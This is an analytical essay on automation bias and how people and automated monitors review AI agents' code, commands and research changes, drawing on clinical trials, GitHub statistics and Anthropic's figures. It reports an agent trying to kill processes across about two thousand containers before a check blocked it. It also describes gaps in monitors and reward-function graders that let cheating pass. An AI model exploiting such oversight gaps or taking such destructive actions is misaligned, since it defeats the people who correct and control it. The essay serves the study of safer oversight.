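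While the radiologists in that experiment were shown a wrong answer, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an AI system fails to flag a problem. Ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the system had missed. The median share of these that readers caught fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the system.

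The set also included 14 healthy cases that the system had wrongly marked. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the system, compared with 21% without it. This may be because a mark gives the reader a particular spot to examine and dismiss, which an unmarked case does not. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* likewise notes that the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. In a lab, this would mean that people are most likely to miss errors when an automated reviewer reports "no issues found".

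### Experiments with language models

Agents usually give their reviewers a page of confident prose, which is very different from a mark on an X-ray. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much closer to reviewing an agent's work. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

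Other doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group it came from. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the cases contained errors, so these averages probably understate the damage in the cases that did. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that every doctor had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that the course did not fully protect them, but not whether it helped.

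Sánchez also describes a 2024 trial that found almost the reverse problem. Fifty doctors worked through complex cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to the model helped so little. The doctors may have asked poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions. A lab's reviewers could both pass an agent's bad changes and block its good ones.

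Both trials used models that are now well behind the best. A stronger model would give these doctors fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot. The problem is also not limited to advice from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. So having a colleague present the agent's summary would probably not make the reviewer much more critical of it.

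### Four reasons people stop checking

Someone who has approved four hundred good changes from an agent has reason to look less closely at the next one. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulator. People caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between higher and lower.

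A person who approves agents' work all day will probably check less as the agents improve, which would make a fault most likely to get through after a long run of good work. Some of this is sensible, since rechecking sound work wastes time. But the reviewer can judge the agent only by the faults she has noticed, and a fault that passes review (an escaped defect) looks to her like a good change until somebody finds it. Careless review therefore makes an agent look more reliable than it is, which seems to justify reviewing it even less carefully.

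**Divided attention.** Participants in the 1993 experiment caught nearly all failures when monitoring was their only job, but missed failures when they also had other tasks to do by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey made attention central to their explanation of both complacency and automation bias. People attend to the tasks that need their input and neglect the one that seems to work without it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors at the end of a shift.

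Many of a lab's reviewers will be directing their own agents and approving other people's changes between those tasks. The attention research predicts that they will miss more defects than colleagues who set aside time only for review. It also predicts that changes approved late in the day will contain more missed defects, which a lab could check in its own records.

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. As tools became rarer, people gave up searching sooner. This prevalence effect occurred without any advice from a machine, so a reviewer who ignored the agent's summary and read all the code herself could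 still miss rare errors because of it.

Nobody has established that the same rates apply to reviewing code, but suppose they do. If agents submit 1,000 changes and 100 are faulty, the reviewers miss 16 faults. If the agents then improve until only ten in 1,000 are faulty, the reviewers miss three. Missed faults have fallen by a factor of about five, even though total faults fell by a factor of ten. If the better agents also submit five times as many changes, the number of missed faults rises back to 15. This is one argument for adding known faults to the queue, so that reviewers find something often enough to keep looking.

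Lisanne Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, argues that automation leaves people poorly equipped to supervise it. Designers automate whatever they can because they consider people unreliable. They leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practices. If the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is also poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right.

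If Bainbridge is right, a lab's first reviewers, who used to write training code by hand, will be better than those who replace them, and the decline will be too gradual for anyone to notice from week to week. Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI detection. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before its introduction and 22.4% during the three months after. The mix of patients may have changed too, so Sánchez treats the drop as an early signal. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt.

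### What has reduced the bias

In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested the effect of holding people accountable on two groups. In a further flight simulation, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Check the box!* reports that this reduced automation bias. It probably matters a great deal what people are accountable for, as the staff who processed Robodebt notices were accountable for how many they completed.

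The results with professionals are less encouraging. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, it made no significant difference, perhaps because professional pilots already answer for their flying every day. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. *Check the box!* describes an experiment in which people used an AI system to select job applicants. Reminding them of their responsibility did not make them check its recommendations more thoroughly. Simply putting reviewers' names on their approvals is therefore unlikely to help a lab much.

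In a second simulator experiment, Skitka tested several other remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* tested heat maps on six radiologists reading 200 mammograms. Heat maps show which parts of an image most influenced an AI system.

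| Remedy | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they must verify every instruction | No significant effect | Skitka |
| Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction | No effect | Skitka |
| Adding a second crew member | No effect | Skitka |
| Explaining automation bias and how to avoid it | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of six, but people missed as many unannounced events as before | Skitka |
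| Telling people about possible system errors | More thorough checking | *Check the box!* |
| Showing a heat map | Cases of automation bias fell from 36% to about 17% | *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* |

Telling people how the machine goes wrong helped somewhat more than telling them to check, which had little effect. A lab could therefore show reviewers real faults from the agent they are reviewing, instead of adding another reminder to the approval page. The heat map result comes from only six people. Sánchez warns that explanations generated after a decision can make people trust a system more without helping them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

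The second crew member may have failed to help because Skitka had given the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to do at the same time, to represent their other duties. A lab that requires two approvals may get the same result if both reviewers are busy and each assumes the other has read the code.

### The Swedish mammography trial

People can also do better with AI than without it, and the best evidence comes from a trial in routine practice. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system helped decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas.

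Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that came to light before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a rate more than 20% higher in the AI group. An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, found that AI-supported screening cut the number of readings by 44%.

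The AI system scored every examination from 1 to 10. The earlier analysis shows how the readers' work varied with the score.

| Score | Share of examinations | Who read them | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One radiologist, with no marks on the image | 6, or about one in 5,000 examinations |
| 8–9 | 16% | One radiologist, first without the marks and then with them | 30, or one in 212 |
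| 10 | 7% | Two radiologists, first without the marks and then with them | 208, or one in 14 |

Radiologists made every decision to call a woman back for more tests, and they could take difficult cases to a meeting. They could see the AI system's score while reading the images. For the women with the highest scores, about 1%, radiologists had instructions to call them back unless the AI system was obviously wrong.

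The trial compared two complete methods, so it can't show which feature was responsible for the improvement. It also had no group read by AI alone, so it didn't measure what the radiologists added. But several details suggest that they did contribute. They called back only 189 of the 490 women with the highest scores, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. They were evidently willing to disagree with the system, even though their instructions leaned toward agreement. They also used information the system did not have. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of the callbacks were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

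The sorting also worked against the prevalence effect. Across the whole AI group, about one examination in 164 led to a cancer diagnosis, but in the pile that two radiologists read it was one in 14. Lång and colleagues expected that knowing the risk would make readers quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk images and slower to raise false alarms in low-risk ones, and they designed the method to use that bias. Readers looked at the image before seeing the marks, which gave them a chance to form their own view, although the score had already given them a strong hint. Twelve of the 16 readers also had a lot of practice, reading at least 5,000 examinations a year.

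The method is weakest among the many low-scored images, where a reader sees thousands of normal images in a row, each with a score suggesting that nothing is wrong. Taib and colleagues' results suggest that readers will tend to miss whatever the system has missed there. The interval cancer figures show that any such misses did not outweigh the gains during the trial. Lång and colleagues still caution that over-reliance could grow once people regard the method as safe.

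A lab could copy much of this. An automated reviewer could score changes by risk, and two people could read the code for the riskiest few percent before seeing the automated reviewer's comments. But the developers of the Swedish system trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, and their database included over 10,000 annotated cancers with biopsy results. A lab is unlikely to have nearly as many confirmed faults in training changes, so its risk scores would be much less trustworthy. The Swedish system also had no part in producing the mammograms. If one model writes a grader and a similar model scores its risk, both may overlook the same loophole, and the change will get a low risk score and people will barely read it.

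### How far the evidence applies to research review

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answer. They knew whether a gauge was in the red zone, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up could settle whether a woman had cancer. A lab that approves a new grader may not learn for months, or ever, whether that was a mistake. Its reviewers therefore get much less feedback from which they could learn that they are checking too little.

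The decisions were also quick. Students in the simulator had ten seconds to respond to a gauge, and Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour. Someone reviewing a training change may have an hour for it and can do things a radiologist can't, such as running the grader on an answer designed to fool it. This might weaken the bias in research. But a long and difficult check is easier to put off, especially when the agent has supplied a clear summary.

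Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps more with tasks where people can easily check its output. In mammography, the system points to a place on the image, and the radiologist can check it quickly by looking there. In open-ended diagnosis, the model supplies a conclusion, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly. If it is right, an agent's memo on why test deletions fell would help reviewers little, because it is as hard to check as a diagnosis. They would do better with an agent that reports the exact line it is unsure of, or an input that makes the grader fail.

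The participants' error rates in these experiments should not be assumed to hold in a lab. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into three of six cases, far more than a good agent is likely to produce. Such frequent errors may have made the participants more suspicious than a real reviewer would be, so the experiments may understate the problem. But no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the participants may also have taken less care than they would at work. A lab will have to measure how many faults its reviewers miss on its own changes.

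## What happens when people review agents' code and actions

Code review leaves better records than review in any other part of AI research. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, stores who submitted each change, who reviewed it, what they wrote and when it was merged. These records can't show whether a reviewer read the code, but they cover hundreds of thousands of decisions that people made in their ordinary work rather than in experiments.

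### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured human review in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organizations. Most of these organizations mainly develop AI. They counted only the AI repositories of the 45 larger organizations with other business, such as Google and Microsoft. They compared the period from October 2025 through June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use. Merged changes rose from about 54,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 162,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

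A merged change counts as reviewed if at least one person other than its author filed a review within eight weeks of its submission, even if that review was only an approval without comment. Bodkin and colleagues detected AI use by looking for traces that agents leave, such as a "Generated with Claude Code" footer or an agent's account as the author. They found traces in 17% of changes by the second quarter of 2026. Many tools leave no traces, so the changes "without detected AI use" must include a good number that agents wrote.

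| Changes | Reviewed by a person | Reviewed, weighting repositories by contributors | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use, March 2024 | 78.0% | 74.1% | 3.90 |
| No detected AI use, June 2026 | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use, June 2026 | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts, March 2024 | 48.2% | 42.7% | 1.35 |
| High-volume accounts, June 2026 | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

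People reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use throughout the period. In the first column of percentages, the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears in the second column. The first column counts every change equally, so a repository where a few people merge thousands of changes heavily influences the result. The second weights each repository's review rate by its number of regular contributors. The difference suggests that most developers work on projects that review both kinds of change about equally, and that a few very productive projects pull the overall rate down. The first column is the relevant one for judging how much unreviewed code gets in.

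The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 changes in some quarter, or roughly five every working day. Bodkin and colleagues call them fleet operators and left them out of the other groups. They selected these accounts by volume alone, so some may run ordinary scripts instead of AI agents. The accounts' share of merged changes rose from under 5% to about 15%, while the share of their changes that anyone reviewed fell below 20%. The fall is much smaller among the 332 repositories active in every quarter studied, where people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026. Much of the decline therefore comes from repositories that were new or had been nearly idle, and established projects have mostly not abandoned review of their busiest accounts.

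Comments fell most sharply. In June 2026, human reviewers left 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes without detected AI use, and 36% as many on changes with it. These figures cover only changes that somebody reviewed, so any drop in the review rate would be in addition to this fall.

Comments are only a proxy for attention, though. A reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add, or raise a problem in a meeting. An automated reviewer may already have made the minor points. The line counts also include generated files, which nobody would read. Bodkin and colleagues' monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewers therefore leave about a quarter fewer comments on each change, and the rest of the fall in comments per line comes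 from the changes being longer. That is less alarming than if comments per change had halved, but someone reading 600 lines as carefully as they used to read 370 should have more to say.

Bodkin and colleagues treat falling comment rates as a reason to check whether a project's people still understand the code, and they propose using oral examinations to do so.

### A company that doubled its output

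Open-source records contain little information about what happens after a change merges. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged changes per engineer. The records cover 802 developers and about 196,000 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI in its own labels.

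The total number of changes tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of changes that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month. Approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer and made up nearly all the extra review. Late in the period, the company also began letting an automated reviewer approve some changes by itself.

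Even so, the share of changes that reverted, or undid, earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. The obvious reading is that most changes hadn't needed the old level of human review.

This argument has some merit. If lighter review had let through many faults that broke the product, ten months was long enough for engineers to start reverting changes in large numbers. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, and their data support that. They also say that reverts don't measure defects, incidents or how hard code is to maintain.

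A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Agents make patching easy, so teams may revert less often even if faults become more common. Problems also become harder to notice as fewer people know the code. In the study, bug-fix changes per developer grew 2.6 times while new features grew 2.1 times, which is weak evidence that faults have become more common. He and colleagues have no records of what each fix was for, so they can't tell whether these were old bugs that people finally had time for or new ones that agents had introduced.

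It is also unclear why the revert rate stayed flat, because human review declined as automated review spread. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. Or human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, so nothing was lost when they reviewed less. The study can't show which explanation is right, and a company would want to know that when deciding whether it can do without the automated reviewer.

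Counting reverts is an even worse way to judge approvals of training changes. The reward function that failed to check the settings file caused no crashes and produced an excellent graph, so nobody would revert it, and a lab counting reverts would record its approval as a success.

Review at the company thinned because of the number of changes, and reviewers don't seem to have been careless about AI-written code in particular. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge.

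### Who does the checking

Agents make code changes easier to write but not easier to check. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about how they handle AI-written changes. Most did not reject such changes on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, reasons that made sense for the project, testing beyond the automated suite, a contributor who answers questions, and someone to maintain the code after it merges.

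If the submitter doesn't explain why a change exists, test it and name an owner for it, the reviewer has to do that work. Rahman and colleagues call this burden "reviewability debt". The survey relies on what people say they do, partly in response to invented scenarios, so it doesn't measure the hours involved. Other research that Rahman and colleagues summarize is mixed on whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. An analysis of about 279,000 review conversations found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code, but He and colleagues found no difference. Another study found that many AI-written changes get no review at all. When people do get involved, they often steer the agent instead of independently checking its work.

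Open-source projects have started writing rules to protect their reviewers. Of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, 118 had a policy on AI contributions, and about three quarters of those policies required a human to be involved.

In a lab, the person who directed the agent is usually a colleague, so a reviewer can ask them why the change exists, but this works only if the colleague knows. Because an agent can write a persuasive rationale in seconds, a good description is no longer decent evidence that a person has thought about the change.

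### What people understand of code they didn't write

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 experienced Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI help.

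The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. A reviewer of an agent's work needs much the same skill. Shen and Tamkin think the gap arose because people working alone ran into more errors and had to fix them.

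Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
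| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. The groups in the first and last rows both had the assistant write the code, and their submissions could have been identical. But the group in the last row spent about four and a half minutes more and could explain what they had submitted. A lab that looks only at the finished change couldn't tell the two groups apart.

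The experiment covered people learning a new tool for half an hour, so it isn't direct evidence about an engineer who has known a codebase for five years. It also used GPT-4o in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, because people need to ask an agent fewer questions, and some of the learning seems to have come from asking them. The main consequence for a lab is that it can't assume the person who directed an agent understands the result. If a reviewer approves a change on that assumption, possibly nobody understands it.

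### Approving single actions

Agents also ask for approval while they work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those ten and approves 99%. Someone who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random approves 97% and will probably catch none of the ten. The worse reviewer has the lower approval rate, so telling the two apart requires knowing what they do with the dangerous requests.

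Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. People may well do better on their own machines, but they would have to reject dangerous commands several times as often before the requests offered much protection.

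Reviewers did better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to decide on actions one at a time approved 40.3% of those in which the agent was overstepping its task. One possible reason is that these participants faced seven such actions each, while Anthropic's testers faced one among many routine requests. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, as the luggage-screening experiments showed. Participants who first wrote their own rules for what the agent could do approved about two thirds of the overreaching actions that the system still asked them about.

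Many users have stopped answering permission requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes how its writer often didn't understand what a command was for, got tired of approving commands anyway, and began to give blanket permission for common ones.

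The same users are far more critical of bigger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A rejection may reflect taste rather than a fault in the plan, but it suggests that people read plans. A plan is also easier to judge than a command because it is written for the person who asked for the work and arrives before anything has happened. A lab is more likely to get a real decision from a researcher by asking about the design of an experiment than by asking about each of the four hundred commands that carry it out.

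Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users approve everything automatically also rises, from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action to watching for trouble, or in the older terms, from being in the loop to being on the loop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, pointing out that experienced users give Claude much more freedom without stepping in much more often.

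Both descriptions fit the numbers. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that experienced users have stopped paying attention, since someone who isn't watching has no reason to interrupt. But it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. Bodkin and colleagues note that an intervention may come from someone who understood the code and saw a flaw, or from someone who saw an error message and asked for another try. Claude also pauses to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, so much of the supervision depends on the agent recognizing that it needs help.

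How much freedom an agent gets depends heavily on who is using it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers to rate how independently their agents worked on 11 kinds of task, and the ratings varied much more between developers than between tasks. Security and compliance work ranked near the bottom, and testing ranked highest, with 53% of developers letting agents work mostly alone. That may be reasonable in ordinary software, but in AI research, models are often rewarded for passing the tests. If a lab lets each researcher choose how closely to supervise, the same test could get an hour of scrutiny on one team and none on another.

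An organization that relies on approvals therefore needs to do more than count them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject what they are shown, and the quality of a sample of reviews. If the approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the policy specifies.

### What automated reviewers catch and miss

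In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the check had let through. It worked as well at the end of a long session as at the start. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still misses 11%.

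Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which people approved the actions, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

In one long session at Anthropic, such a check stopped Claude when it tried to kill processes across about two thousand containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A tired person reviewing their sixtieth request of the day might have let it continue.

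But the check screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Writing a bad reward function only changes a local file, so it fits none of these categories. A lab could run every agent behind this check and still train its next model with a reward function that rewards cheating. Anthropic itself recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

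Automated reviewers that read the code of a change can in principle find such a flaw. The best published figure on their performance is still Anthropic's estimate that automated review would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind its past incidents. Existing checks had missed all of those bugs, so that third is in addition to what the checks already caught. Automated review may do better on easier bugs, which never caused an incident because somebody caught them first. But Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, and people would soon learn to ignore a reviewer that raised twenty baseless objections for every serious bug it caught.

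Those bugs were also human mistakes, whereas by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Claude now usually reviews code that Claude wrote.

A model reviewing its own work is likely to overlook some of the same things twice. Suppose an agent submits changes containing ten faults. Four are slips, such as a reversed comparison, and six come from overlooking something, such as the fact that a settings file can switch off a test. A second copy of the model may catch all four slips, but if it also overlooks the settings file, it will miss the other six, and running it five more times won't help much. A reviewer with an unrelated blind spot might miss four of the ten faults, but mostly different ones, so few would get past both reviewers.

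The size of this effect in practice is an open question. A second copy has some advantages. It starts fresh, it can get different instructions, and finding a hole in a finished grader may be easier than writing a grader without holes. Human colleagues also share blind spots, especially if they trained in the same place and work closely together. A lab can reduce shared blind spots by using a model from another developer as the reviewer, or by having the reviewer write down how it would cheat a grader before it sees the code.

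Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says that staff now have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read the code another copy wrote. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues argue that nobody has shown AI review to be an adequate replacement for human understanding, and that labs should not treat it as one until someone does.

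Automated review also changes what the human reviewer does. The absence of marks from the AI system led the radiologists to miss more cancers, and a "no issues found" message at the top of a change could influence an engineer in the same way. The rise in approvals without comments at the company He and colleagues studied is consistent with this, although reviewers with twice the workload would probably have commented less anyway. For its riskiest changes, a lab can at least hide the automated verdict until the reviewer has written down their own.

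## What the leading labs ask people to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research is now done by agents, and both say that people direct the work. The figures give much more detail about the agents than about the people. They are still enough to establish a few things about human review at these companies, judged by the five conditions of access, understanding, time, authority and effect.

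### Directing and reviewing at Anthropic

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because engineers now direct and review code instead of typing it. The company concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But line counts are a reasonable measure of a reviewer's workload, because someone has to read every line, useful or not.

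If every merged line still had one human reader, the typical engineer would be reading eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Engineers would have to do the extra reading in the time they save by not typing. That may not be enough time, judging by Wilmers and colleagues' estimate of how long even non-technical staff would need to read their agents' output.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. This is the principle from computer engineering that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that don't will limit the whole. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent cuts the writing to a few minutes, the total falls from ten hours to about two, nearly all of it review. Going much faster then requires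 reviewing faster or reviewing less, so the pressure on reviewers grows as the agents improve.

In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use Claude, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Reading 800 fixes at fifteen minutes each would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, and Anthropic doesn't say how many anyone read. The engineer could also have checked the fixes by counting errors, which is easier, but the count falls whether a fix removes the cause of an error or only stops the system from reporting it. Someone would have to read at least a sample of the fixes to know which they did.

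Anthropic also quotes some of its employees anonymously. One had not written any code for about five months. Another describes good days when everything is automated and nothing they do seems to matter, and bad days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The bad days show what it feels like to fail the understanding condition, though one person's account is weak evidence about a whole company. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it.

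Another employee misses the small favors colleagues used to do for each other, such as helping to get a script running, which created "a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster, and nobody owes it a favor in return. Reviewers may also lose useful knowledge, because a colleague who helped debug an experiment knows things about it that the memo leaves out.

According to Anthropic, staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, even on the most open-ended tasks. By May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of those tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. This way of working resembles management by exception, in which a person steps in only when something goes wrong. It depends on someone noticing the problem.

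The success rate doesn't measure whether anybody would notice mistakes. A session counts as successful if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did the task without needing correction. People don't correct work they never look at, so a session with a mistake can count as a success unless the judging model spots it. Better models probably explain most of a rise that large, but if people had also started checking less, the success rate would have gone up a little further.

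### Who rates the work and who watches it

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic measured the first on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of the measured work in August, which is level 4, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

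On Epoch AI's scale, levels up to 2 are defined as those where a person either does the work or reviews all of it. Less than a tenth of Anthropic's measured research is at those levels. The higher levels don't specify how much of the work a person checks.

Anthropic made these ratings largely with Claude. It sampled its internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It sorted these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the company carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the levels.

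A model rating its own contribution might be biased in either direction, but the records are probably the bigger problem. A careful review and a nominal one can look the same in the records, so no rater relying on them could tell the two apart. It would help if the people who did the work rated a few hundred of the same tasks, since they know what they read.

Anthropic's oversight figures cover what agents do on its systems. One monitor checks each action before the agent takes it, and blocks or adjusts dangerous ones. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000 in total. This figure, like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests, means little without an independent count of how many actions were dangerous.

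Another monitor goes through transcripts afterwards. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look, and about 50 of the highest priority, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged, go to people.

A small team can properly read fifty transcripts a week. Sorting by priority should also counteract the prevalence effect, as in the Swedish mammography trial, but in that trial a radiologist still looked at every image. In this process at Anthropic, no human reads the other 99,950 flagged transcripts or any that the monitor didn't flag.

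Like the automated check on Claude Code's commands, this arrangement is aimed at misconduct, so the fifty transcripts would probably not include one from an agent that wrote a faulty reward function. People read the transcripts after the agent has acted, so they can spot a pattern but can't stop the action they are reading about. None of this replaces the review of training changes, which the figures barely cover. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators inside access to check figures like these.

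### OpenAI's interventions and its pause in training

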